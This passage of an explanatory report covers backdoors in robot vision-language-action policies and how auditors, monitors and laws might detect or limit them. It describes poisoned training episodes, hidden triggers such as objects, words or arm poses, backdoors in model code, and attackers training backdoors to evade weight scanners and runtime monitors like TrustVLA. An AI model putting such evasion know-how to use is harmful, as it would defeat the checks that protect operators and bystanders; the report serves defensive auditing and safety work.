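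The objection is strongest for large models with secret data. For a short fine-tuning run, an auditor may be able to do the retraining that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible for large commercial models. Peng and colleagues needed about 17 hours on four A100 processors to fine-tune OpenVLA on one suite. Those 68 GPU-hours would cost $136 at the two-dollar rate assumed earlier. An auditor with the integrator's training recipe and declared data could train 19 copies without the disputed episode for about $2,600. If the integrator's policy had also been trained without that episode, it would have only a one-in-twenty chance of fitting the episode better than all 19 copies. This comparison doesn't need the saved intermediate checkpoints that a replay of the original run needs, but the integrator must be willing to hand over everything else.

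### Random markers and held-back episodes

A contributor can avoid the comparison problem by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a *canary*, a meaningless marker picked at random from a large set of equally likely alternatives. One of their examples is a random nine-digit number in each article that a news publisher posts. To test a model later, the publisher measures how well it fits every possible number and looks at where the real one ranks. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of alternatives and the test counts a rank of $k$ or better as a match, then

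$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

In any model's ranking, at most $k$ alternatives can occupy the top $k$ places. If the model has had no contact with the marker, the randomly chosen alternative is therefore among them with a probability of at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With 1,000 alternatives and a cut-off at the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1 percent. Calculating this bound requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data.

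For a robot dataset, the marker could be a small, harmless gesture chosen from 1,000 possible ones and recorded in a few extra episodes with an unusual code in the instruction. Before uploading the data, the contributor should publish a hash of the choice combined with some random characters. Otherwise she could wait for the model's release and then claim that whichever gesture it made most often was the marker.

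A developer's data preparation may remove such a marker. The SmolVLA team's relabelling could have deleted the code, and a filter for poisoned episodes might well remove the marker too, since markers and poisoned episodes are both deliberately unusual.

Another approach is to test a whole dataset at once, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If scores are roughly normally distributed and independent, averaging $k$ of them raises the AUC to

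$$\text{AUC}_k = \Phi\big(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For LLaVA's 0.567, this gives about 0.65 with five examples and 0.88 with fifty. Hu and colleagues did better than that and passed 0.8 with sets of only five. They also varied the model's *temperature*, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and found that raising it spoiled the answers to training examples more than the answers to others.

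The assumption that episodes are independent is the weak one for robot data. Episodes in a typical community dataset probably share a table, a camera and an operator. If that table is easy for the model, all the scores shift together, and averaging doesn't cancel the error.

*Dataset inference* deals with this by comparing published data with similar data the owner kept private. Maini and colleagues, who developed a version for language models, suggested that a writer could use unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final article differs from its drafts, and that publishing something changes what other people write. Their example is a Harry Potter novel whose author picked the hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the novel would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because fans and reviewers have written so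 much about him.

A robotics lab could easily meet the first objection by recording 1,000 episodes, holding back 100 at random and publishing the rest. If a policy later fitted the published 900 clearly better than the private 100, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The second objection is weaker for robots, since few people make derivative works from robot episodes, but it still applies. Another company might use the published episodes to generate synthetic ones, as NVIDIA did with its own demonstrations for GR00T N1. A policy trained on those synthetic episodes could fit the originals well even if its developer had never downloaded them.

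### Watermarks in datasets

A dataset watermark is a pattern planted in a dataset so that a model trained on the data responds in a recognisable way. For text, Zhang and colleagues report that a test can detect a watermark when as little as 5 percent of the training text carries it.

Guo and colleagues propose watermarking robot data with State Backdoor, their attack triggered by the arm's starting pose. The publisher adds episodes that start from a secret pose and continue with a predefined behaviour. To test a policy, the publisher tries many candidate poses and ranks them by how closely the policy's response matches that behaviour. In tests with datasets for five tasks, the secret pose ranked first 97.3 percent of the time on average and in the top ten 99.7 percent of the time. The watermark survived light fine-tuning but weakened as fine-tuning continued, so it might be faint in a policy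 that an integrator had spent weeks adapting.

Guo and colleagues calculate that random guessing would almost never produce such results, but this is convincing only if the publisher picks the secret pose at random, as with a canary. For the attack, they searched for especially effective poses, and a policy that had never seen the data might also react oddly to a pose chosen that way. The watermark also puts a hidden movement into every robot trained on the data. That movement must be harmless, and users would have good reason to object if nobody told them about it.

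### Ownership marks in policies

Model developers can mark their policies as well as their data, which helps establish lineage. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes GuardVLA, which marks a policy by fine-tuning it on images that contain a faint hidden pattern. The developer also trains private replacements for two parts of the policy: the *projector*, which passes image features to the language model, and the part that outputs actions. To test a suspect policy, the developer swaps in these replacements. The altered model then outputs the probability that it carries the mark, rather than robot actions.

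In simulation, marked versions of three policies averaged at least 99.7 percent on this check, and unmarked ones averaged at most 0.6 percent. The mark survived further training on other tasks, rounding the weights to four bits, and an attempt to train it away. But such a test can easily lead to the wrong person being accused. With an earlier design, a clean policy that somebody else had trained scored 98 percent after the researchers swapped in only the part that gives the probability.

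The person running the check needs to be able to swap components inside the suspect model, which a supplier may refuse. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, from June 2026, needs only recordings of what the robot saw and did. For some chunks of actions, the supplier takes the random numbers $z$ from which a flow-matching policy starts and mixes in numbers $r$ generated from a secret key:

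$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta r$$

$\beta$ controls the strength of the mark. If $z$ and $r$ are independent and each have variance 1, then $z'$ has variance $(1-\beta^2)+\beta^2 = 1$, so the starting numbers look as random as before to anyone without the key. To check a robot, the supplier searches for starting numbers that would have made its own model produce the observed movements, then compares them with the real key and 32 decoys.

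One run of π0.5 gives only moderate evidence, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. With 16 runs, the test detected the mark every time in all four combinations of policy and robot at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 percent, though the actual rate reached 2.4 percent in one combination. Strongly smoothing or jittering π0.5's movements cut detection below 20 percent, even with 64 runs, and hardly affected the robot's success rate. A supplier that gives each customer a different key can also tell whose copy was resold.

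This mark depends on the software that draws the random numbers, so it disappears when someone runs the weights with ordinary software. It therefore suits a supplier that keeps its policy on a server or in a sealed package. If a competitor trains a new policy on the marked robot's movements, the new policy won't carry the mark.

### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor who has the weights of both models can often test whether one descends from the other, even without a planted mark. If the integrator kept SmolVLA's backbone frozen, the backbone weights should exactly match the public release. But SmolVLA's developers also froze that backbone, which came from SmolVLM-2, so a match shows only that the policy descends from SmolVLM-2. To show that it descends from SmolVLA, the auditor has to compare the action component, which the SmolVLA team trained.

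LoRA leaves a more distinctive trace. Because its correction is a product of two thin matrices, subtracting the true parent leaves a matrix of low *rank*, meaning that a few rows determine all the others. Suppose a matrix in the delivered policy and the same matrix in a candidate parent are

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 3 \\ 7 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 1 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' - W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

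The bottom row of the difference is exactly twice the top row, which would be very unlikely if the parent were unrelated. In a real matrix with thousands of rows, an adapter of the size Peng and colleagues used for OpenVLA leaves a difference of rank at most 32. Rounding the weights afterwards makes this pattern less exact, so the auditor would look for a difference that is mostly low-rank.

After full fine-tuning, the auditor can only test whether the two files are much closer than those of independently trained models would be. Closeness doesn't show which file came first, or whether both descend from a third, though upload dates and signed records can help establish this. If the auditor can see only actions, comparing the policies' normal behaviour is a poor substitute for comparing the files, because unrelated policies that do the same task well will move in similar ways.

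### Who can answer which question

| Test | Audit question | Who can run it | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Contents, for one episode or dataset | Anyone with the recordings | Actions on stored images; probabilities for some scores |
| Random marker | Contents, for the marked dataset | The contributor who chose the marker | Actions on stored images |
| Held-back episodes | Contents, for one dataset | A publisher that kept a random sample private | Actions on stored images |
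| Starting-pose watermark | Contents, for the marked dataset | The dataset's publisher | Control of the arm's starting pose |
| GuardVLA | Lineage | The base model's developer | Ability to swap components |
| Keyed random numbers | Lineage of a running service | The supplier that issued the key | Recorded observations and actions |
| Weight comparison | Lineage | Anyone with both files | Full weights |

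The warehouse owner can't run most of these tests alone. The most practical request is probably for a comparison between the deployed model's weights, which the integrator has, and the public base checkpoint. An auditor could do this in an afternoon and tell the owner the result without sharing the deployed weights.

Each test can support a claim that a developer used particular data or a particular parent model, but none can establish that the developer didn't. The auditor has to choose what to look for, and testing every public dataset wouldn't solve this. If an auditor tested 10,000 unused datasets using a method with a 1 percent false-positive rate, about 100 would falsely match, and the auditor still couldn't test recordings that a company had kept private.

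Testing for poisoned episodes also requires a copy of them. An auditor who has one can check for the backdoor directly, as well as estimate whether the episodes were in the training data. Each poisoned episode contains the trigger, so if the policy moves the arm toward the planted pose when run on one, the auditor has found the backdoor. An attacker can prevent this test by deleting the upload after a developer has copied it, provided nobody outside the developer kept a copy.

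## Searching a model for backdoors without its training data

If nobody kept a copy of the poisoned episodes, an auditor has to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The simplest search is to run the arm many times and watch what it does, which the warehouse owner can do without help.

### What 500 good trials show

Suppose the trigger turns up in one ordinary scene in 10,000. The chance that 500 trials include it at least once is

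$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the owner would need about 30,000 trials. At 15 seconds each, those would take 125 hours of continuous running, and the result might be one dropped box that nobody thinks twice about.

One scene in 10,000 is also a generous assumption, because the attacker picks the trigger and will avoid anything an acceptance test is likely to include. The trigger "!Imperio", for example, would not come up in ordinary warehouse instructions. Many of the backdoored policies described earlier did almost as well as clean ones in ordinary tests, so 500 successful trials are weak evidence that a policy has no backdoor.

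The owner can improve the odds of finding a backdoor by testing likely triggers. Testing 200 objects five times each takes 1,000 trials, or a little over four hours, and would probably expose a strong backdoor triggered by any one of them. But some backdoors need a combination of triggers. One described earlier needed a blue cube together with the word "magic", and 200 objects make 19,900 pairs even before counting words. Syeda and Elmahallawy also describe backdoors that certain instructions keep dormant while the physical trigger is present, so a tester could use the right object and still miss the backdoor because of how the instruction was worded.

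Watching is more useful after something has gone wrong. If the arm drops a box and the saved images show a red mug on the table, the owner can put the mug back and try again. An arm that normally drops one box in twenty would drop three in a row by chance only about once in 8,000 times. The owner should also try a few other unfamiliar objects, since any of them might confuse a policy that nobody has poisoned.

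### Fine-tuning, filtering, pruning and resetting weights

Engineers already had several remedies for backdoors in other kinds of neural network. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tried them on OpenVLA policies with the BadVLA backdoor, which comes from poisoned fine-tuning, and the INFUSE backdoor, which an attacker builds into a base checkpoint. Their version of ASR is the share of normal success that the trigger destroys:

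$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0}\right)$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the success rates without and with the trigger. The table gives averages over four LIBERO suites, with 500 attempts per suite and condition. The last row shows the paper's own method.

| Remedy | BadVLA: success without trigger | BadVLA: ASR | INFUSE: success without trigger | INFUSE: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
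| None | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 96% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Random noise in the image | 94% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Resetting the most-changed weights | 96% | 99.9% | 94% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 97% | 7.0% | 96% | 2.2% |

The INFUSE policies had already been fine-tuned on clean data, a step integrators take for other reasons but which could also remove a backdoor. On the two suites where Fu and colleagues tested the policy before and after this fine-tuning, it failed all 500 triggered attempts both times. This result from a second team supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that the backdoor survives.

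Compression and noise destroy fine detail in the image, but a patch or a mug is a large, simple shape that remains recognizable. Noise also cut the BadVLA policy's normal success rate from 94 to 85 percent on LIBERO-10, the suite with the most cluttered scenes.

To reset weights, the auditor ranks the parts of the network by how far they differ from a clean base checkpoint and restores the 20 percent that differ most. For INFUSE, the attack success rate after the reset ranged from 20.9 percent on one suite to 98.9 percent on another, so an auditor would have to know the trigger and test it before relying on the method. The base checkpoint must also be clean. If the integrator started from a tampered copy and the auditor compares the policy with that same copy, the backdoor won't show up as a difference.

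Pruning removes parts of the network that look suspicious. When Fu and colleagues pruned an INFUSE policy, it completed none of 500 ordinary tasks on one suite. The highest success rate in their other pruning runs was 43 percent. Several of these runs were incomplete, and more careful pruning might do less damage, but these results give an integrator no reason to try pruning on an arm that is needed for work.

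Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can leave a backdoor working, though some defenders hope it will erase one. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, tested this on vision-language models, including PaliGemma, the backbone of π0. PaliGemma's backdoor still worked 96 percent of the time after rounding to four bits. Rounding to eight bits disabled the backdoor, but the model's answers to ordinary questions then matched those of the unaltered model only 39 percent of the time.

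### Looking for the trigger while the robot runs

*TrustVLA* (July 2026) checks each camera image as it arrives and leaves the weights alone. It assumes that the user runs an open policy on their own computer, can read its internal states and attention values, and can alter an image before the policy acts on it. The user has a small set of clean runs from where the robot works, but has no poisoned data and does not know what the trigger looks like. The attacker is assumed to have altered the policy before delivery and to use a trigger that occupies a small area of the image.

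The method starts from a measure of uncertainty. OpenVLA divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. At each layer of the network, the software passes the internal values for a patch through the language model's output stage, which gives a score to every entry in a vocabulary of size $V$. It turns the scores into positive numbers and adds them up to get the total evidence $E$. The uncertainty for that patch is

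$$\text{EU} = \frac{V}{E + 2V}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four entries and three patches have evidence of 2, 8 and 24. Their uncertainties are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.125. Fu and colleagues explain what they observed by suggesting that a trigger raises the evidence across many patches together. If it multiplies all three values by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. These are much closer to each other, so there is less contrast between the box, the bin and the bare table.

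A uniform picture could have innocent causes, so the software combines three signs: low uncertainty overall, unusually high evidence, and an unusual spread of uncertainty in the first layer. It scales each by its normal range in the clean runs and adds them to get a score $R$. It raises an alarm when $R$ exceeds

$$\tau = Q(R_{\text{clean}}) + \lambda\,\text{MAD}(R_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $Q$ is a high percentile of the clean scores, MAD is their median distance from the median, and $\lambda$ sets the safety margin. As an example with invented numbers, take clean scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1. If $Q$ is the highest score and $\lambda$ is 3, the threshold is $4 + 3 = 7$.

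Suppose an image then scores 12. The software looks for patches that receive more attention in the network's late layers than in the network as a whole, because the trigger tends to be in those patches. A working policy also attends to the box it has to pick up, so the software covers the candidate regions one at a time and recomputes the score. If the score is 11 with the box covered and 5 with the mug covered, the software rules out the box and accepts the mug as the likely cause, because only 5 is below the threshold. It then fills in that part of the image to match the surroundings, and the policy acts as if the mug were not there.

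The region can cover at most 16 of the 256 patches, or about 6 percent of the image. If no region that small lowers the score, the software reports a fault and the robot should stop.

### How well the monitor works

TrustVLA raised an alarm in 1,989 of 2,000 triggered attempts with BadVLA and in all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised none in 4,000 clean attempts. After the repair, BadVLA policies completed between 84.0 and 97.6 percent of triggered tasks, up from zero. Most of the remaining failures came from covering the wrong area. On LIBERO-10, TrustVLA detected the trigger every time, but the policy completed only 84.0 percent of tasks. When Fu and colleagues gave TrustVLA the trigger's location, the completion rate rose to 91.6 percent.

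In clean runs, the monitoring took an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds per prediction, compared with just over 100 milliseconds for the policy itself. In a separate test on saved data, the false-alarm rate fell from 17.2 percent with five clean samples to 2.5 percent with forty. Collecting forty clean runs of 15 seconds each would occupy the warehouse arm for ten minutes.

The results were weaker on a real arm. Fu and colleagues put a backdoored π0.5 on a six-joint arm with two cameras and used a purple block as the trigger. When the task was to put toy strawberries in a bowl, an unpoisoned policy succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts. The backdoored policy succeeded in 17 without the trigger and 1 with it. Adding TrustVLA raised success with the trigger to 15. In a block-stacking task, TrustVLA raised success with the trigger from 1 to 24 of 30 attempts. Fu and colleagues describe the π0.5 tests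 as a check that the method can transfer without being tuned for that model. But even with TrustVLA, half the strawberry attempts failed when the trigger was present, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants the arm to be unreliable.

TrustVLA addresses only part of the problem. It would have no small region to cover if the trigger were a word in the instruction, as in the Lego experiment, or the arm's starting pose. If the trigger were a filter over the whole image or part of the object the robot must handle, TrustVLA should at best stop the robot. The threshold is also reliable only if the clean runs contain no trigger. If the trigger were a poster that had hung behind the table since installation, the software might learn to treat its effects as normal.

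An attacker who knows about the monitor could train a backdoor to imitate clean signals. Fu and colleagues still caught every triggered attempt in a small test of this attack, with 50 attempts per setting, but they do not claim that the method withstands such attackers in general.

To install the monitor, the warehouse owner needs access to the policy's internal states, and normally has to ask the integrator for it. This works if the backdoor came from a contributor or a tampered base checkpoint. If the integrator planted the backdoor, the owner would be relying on the attacker to help detect it.

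Two other systems check the robot's observations while it works. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method from an overlapping team, which masks image regions with abnormal attention and reconstructs the image without the trigger. *TMT* (2026) aims to detect triggers during tasks new to the detector, and reports a 100 percent detection rate on a real robot with no observed false rejections. Each team evaluated its own method. None of the three systems can be used to show a buyer before delivery that a policy is safe, because they react only once the trigger is in front of the camera.

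### Reading a checkpoint for trigger words

An auditor with the model's weights might find a backdoor before its trigger ever appears. The 2026 work on this covers language models and vision-language models, and nobody seems to have tested these methods on a robot policy.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers trigger words without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s$ with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in a handful of clean fine-tuned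 models:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

As an invented example, suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and has a clean mean of 8 and a deviation of 2, so its $z$ is 0.5. "Ledger" scores only 5, but its clean mean is 2 and its deviation is 0.5, so its $z$ is 6 and it goes to the top of the list. In one of Khilar's tests, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

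The method identified a correct trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, one of which, SmolLM2, belongs to the same family as the language model inside SmolVLA. Khilar then built attacks against the method. When the attacker penalised the signal that the method detects during training, the method recovered no triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. After Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time, so the signal is also of little help for repairs.

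*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of examining what fine-tuning changed in backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter language model. The best method translates differences in the weights into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. Other methods compare the base and fine-tuned models' internal activity or output probabilities on ordinary text. An attacker can defeat these by training the model to act like its base whenever the trigger is absent, and can defeat the weight comparison with other tricks. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use at least one method that compares weights and one that compares activity or outputs.

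As a control that many studies lack, they also trained models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. An auditor who finds a suspicious word therefore still has to test whether it changes what the model does.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, a language-model agent inspected the weights of vision-language models without running them or seeing a clean copy. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. However, the set of models was small, and all the backdoors came from direct edits to a few weights, which left abrupt local irregularities. Training a backdoor into a model might change the weights more smoothly.

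Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, scan the text encoder of models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with captions. They search for an artificial input that makes the encoder's internal values for all the words in a sentence nearly identical, as a backdoor trigger does. A scan takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. Across 3,600 models, the method achieved an F1 score of 89.9 percent, a measure that reflects both missed backdoors and false alarms. They also found backdoor-like behaviour that nobody had planted in OpenAI's official CLIP, and had to add a filter for such cases. An auditor who finds a strange response in a robot policy could likewise be unsure whether anyone planted it.

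These methods would need a lot of adaptation before they could help the warehouse. OpenVLA and SmolVLA use SigLIP's image encoder but leave out the text encoder, which is the part Wang and colleagues scan. If the integrator fine-tuned SmolVLA with its backbone frozen, the language model's weights have not changed, so Khilar's subtraction would give zero there. Any backdoor from fine-tuning would be in the action component, which receives processed features and outputs joint targets. A list of suspicious words can't directly describe a trigger such as a blue mug, or an arm that opens its gripper at the wrong moment.

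### Backdoors in the model's code

An auditor could examine every weight and still miss a backdoor in the code that runs the model. That code defines the model's architecture, and someone can add a few lines that check for a trigger and alter the network's internal values when it appears. This can work even if nobody tampered with the training.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to review such code. Each reviewer received a clean file and a backdoored file for each of two vision-language models and had 15 minutes to say which version they preferred. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present,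 described roughly how it would work, and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found one of the two backdoors, and several others pointed to harmless code.

Twenty minutes is short, and 14 people are too few for a precise detection rate. But the task was easier than a real audit, because the reviewers already had the right files. The malicious lines made up only 1 to 1.5 percent of a file.

If a trusted version of the model code exists, such as an official software release, a better method is to use a program to list every line that differs in the downloaded copy. This doesn't work when developers publish a new architecture with its own code, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

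Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that measures how much the model's internal values change from one layer to the next and compares the pattern with clean examples. On one model it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of clean ones. On the other it caught 92.4 percent and wrongly flagged 9.9 percent. Even the lower false alarm rate would be hard to tolerate on a robot. SmolVLA makes a new prediction about every 1.7 seconds, so a 2.6 percent rate would produce nearly one false alarm a minute. The detector would need a much stricter threshold, and would then probably miss more triggers.

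### What theory says about a "clean" certificate

Better tools may close some of these gaps, but there is a limit to what any inspection can achieve. As Khilar explains, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant certain backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect, even with all the weights. In symbols, for every test $A$ that finishes in a feasible time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(W_{\text{clean}}) = 1] - \Pr[A(W_{\text{backdoor}}) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

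where an output of 1 means "suspicious" and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. If a laboratory's test passes 95 percent of honest models of this kind, it must also pass practically 95 percent of the backdoored ones.

The proof assumes that the attacker constructs the weights directly. It covers two-layer networks that rely on randomly chosen features, which are far simpler than a VLA. It also assumes that two problems, both of which involve finding a faint hidden pattern in data that looks random, are too hard to solve in practice. Ordinary encryption relies on the difficulty of other problems in much the same way. Khilar cites later proofs that extend the idea to pretrained image networks, including vision transformers, which many VLAs use as image encoders. For some networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail.

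At least some of the backdoors in today's experiments can still be detected. TrustVLA found nearly all the triggers it was designed to find. Detection may also be easier in theory when the attacker can only contribute data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning works only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples. An auditor with the weights can then, in principle, reconstruct the trigger. So a volunteer who uploads bad episodes probably can't plant a perfectly hidden backdoor, but a supplier or checkpoint publisher who controls the weights might be able to.

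No laboratory can honestly certify from the weights alone that an arbitrary policy has no backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports a laboratory demonstration in which backdoors in image models passed published scanners.

A certificate can still be useful if its claim is narrower. It could include the policy's hash, the tests used, the kinds of trigger they cover, and how often each test missed a backdoor that the laboratory itself had planted. The warehouse owner would learn, for example, that an auditor had tested for triggers involving objects on the table but not for phrases or starting poses.

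### Limiting the damage

The owner can also limit what the arm can do, whichever policy controls it. A separate safety controller can stop the arm when it moves too fast, pushes too hard or leaves a permitted area. Its rules don't depend on camera images or instructions, so a trigger such as a mug or a strange word has no effect on them.

A speed limit helps more than one might expect, because the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed:

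$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

If the moving part of the arm and its box together weigh 4 kilograms, they carry 2 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. The arm also takes longer to move each box at the lower speed, which is the main reason an owner might set the limit too high.

The controller has to be independent of the policy's supplier. If a routine update can change the limits, a malicious supplier can raise them. If the limits are settings on the computer that runs the policy, someone who breaks into that computer through a flaw like the one in LeRobot can change them too.

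| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | The energy of a collision | A box dropped from a height |
| Force limit | Crushing and hard pushing | Contact with something sharp or hot |
| Permitted area | Reaching towards people or other equipment | Anything inside the area |
| Gripper that opens only over the table or bin | Drops along the way | A box placed in the wrong bin |
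| Barcode scanner at the bin | Mistakes that go unnoticed | Harm that happens before the scan |

Many published backdoors would stay within speed and force limits. The arm that threw fried chicken into a rubbish can might have moved at a safe speed. *TMT* gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife, which could injure someone even if the arm doesn't move.

Stopping the robot also has risks. An arm that freezes while holding a heavy box over a walkway is a hazard, and one that releases its grip when it loses power is worse. Anyone who learns what triggers the monitor can also halt the robot at will, although most owners would prefer an unwanted stop to the robot throwing a box.

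The warehouse should base its limits on the worst the arm could do with the things within its reach. With light cardboard boxes and a table behind a barrier, that may be some broken goods and a few wrong deliveries, and a speed limit and a barcode scanner would prevent much of it. The same policy on an arm that hands tools to a person would need far stricter limits, and some tools probably shouldn't be within its reach at all.

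## What laws and contracts oblige suppliers to show

A description of the policy's training data would make it easier to set the arm's limits. Several laws now require companies to document training data or software, and a contract can require more. But most of the records these laws require go to a regulator rather than the buyer, and the strictest rules on training data may not apply to an arm that moves boxes.

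These are the main instruments as of December 2026:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who may read the record | Applies from | What the end user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Everyone | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | A public summary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Authorities and assessment bodies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Instructions for use |
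| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly machine manufacturers | National authorities, on request | 20 January 2027; AI additions by 2 August 2028 | Instructions and the identity of safety software |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of products with digital elements | Authorities, on request | Reporting 11 September 2026; most other duties 11 December 2027 | Warnings about exploited flaws |
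| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | Everyone | 1 January 2026 | A web page about the training data |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public generative services | Regulators | 15 August 2023 | No right to training records |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Companies that a contract or law commits to it | Customers and assessors | Published 2025 | Safety information, none of it on training data |

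### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model, usually its developer, must publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template, which developers of open models must also complete. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

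The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The provider names the large public datasets it used, lists the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, and describes other sources in general terms. It also selects one of three size ranges for each kind of data. The middle range for video runs from 10,000 to 1 million hours, so the roughly 40,000 hours behind GR00T N1.7 and the more than 430,000 behind GR00T 2 would fall in the same range. The provider doesn't have to disclose its mixing weights.

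A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind used in training. SmolVLA's pool shows how much this can leave out. Its 481 datasets have 10.6 million frames in total, or about 22,000 each on average, while the cut-off would be

$$0.03 \times 10{,}600{,}000 = 318{,}000 \text{ frames}.$$

The form would require a community dataset's name only if the dataset were more than fourteen times the average size. Bühler and Schutera's projected attack, which would poison 1 percent of the episodes, could stay below the cut-off even if the attacker uploaded everything as one dataset.

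The form requires even less detail about private recordings. Providers name datasets obtained from other companies only if those datasets are already publicly known. A company's own robot recordings would probably go under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough. Physical Intelligence's paper on π0, with its counts of robots and tasks, may already contain more detail than the form requires.

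The form is more useful for tracing a model's lineage. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's general-purpose model must name the original model and summarise the data it added. If the provider of a model released before August 2025 can't recover some of the information, it must state and justify the gap, so an auditor would at least learn what is missing.

NVIDIA has published a completed summary for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, a vision-language model. The summary identifies three released versions of the model by their repository addresses and gives a contact address in Germany, so an auditor knows which files it covers and where to send questions.

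The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular content was used to train the model. The summary is therefore a published statement, enforceable by a fine. Like a model card, it is weak evidence that the provider used no other training data.

### A robot policy or only its backbone

A VLA needs a summary only if it is a general-purpose model. The European Commission (2025) gives a rule of thumb in its guidelines that a model is general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

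A typical VLA fails the second part because it outputs a list of joint targets, which is neither language nor a picture. Its backbone passes, since it can answer questions in text. Some policies produce both text and actions. π0.5, for example, can write out the next subtask before it moves.

The compute threshold matters too, because many robot backbones are small. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. The language model behind SmolVLA's backbone has about 360 million weights, and its developers trained it on about 4 trillion tokens:

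$$6 \times (3.6 \times 10^{8}) \times (4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{21}$$

That is less than a tenth of the threshold, and image training probably doesn't make up the difference. For Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, the same estimate gives $8.4 \times 10^{22}$, just below the threshold. OpenVLA's robot training could have added at most about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$, even with every processor running at its full rated speed, and training the image encoders added some more. Whether OpenVLA crosses the threshold therefore depends on how the computation is counted.

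The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that does not meet it still counts as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. If a developer advertises a policy for dozens of household jobs on several kinds of robot, that is arguably evidence of such generality. However, the Commission considers that no other modality confers as wide a range of capabilities as language. Its examples of models out of scope include ones for playing video games and for modelling physical systems, but none of the examples it gives, in or out of scope, is a robot policy.

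The more natural reading is that a large backbone counts but a policy that only outputs movements doesn't. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The answer might also differ when one company makes both the backbone and the robot policy. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pretraining run as further development of the same model, not as a new one. On this reading, Google, which trained Gemini and then developed robot policies from it, might have to add the robot data to its summary, while a start-up that built the same kind of policy on another company's backbone might not have to disclose anything.

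The warehouse's integrator almost certainly isn't a provider of a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and training on fifty demonstrations uses far less.

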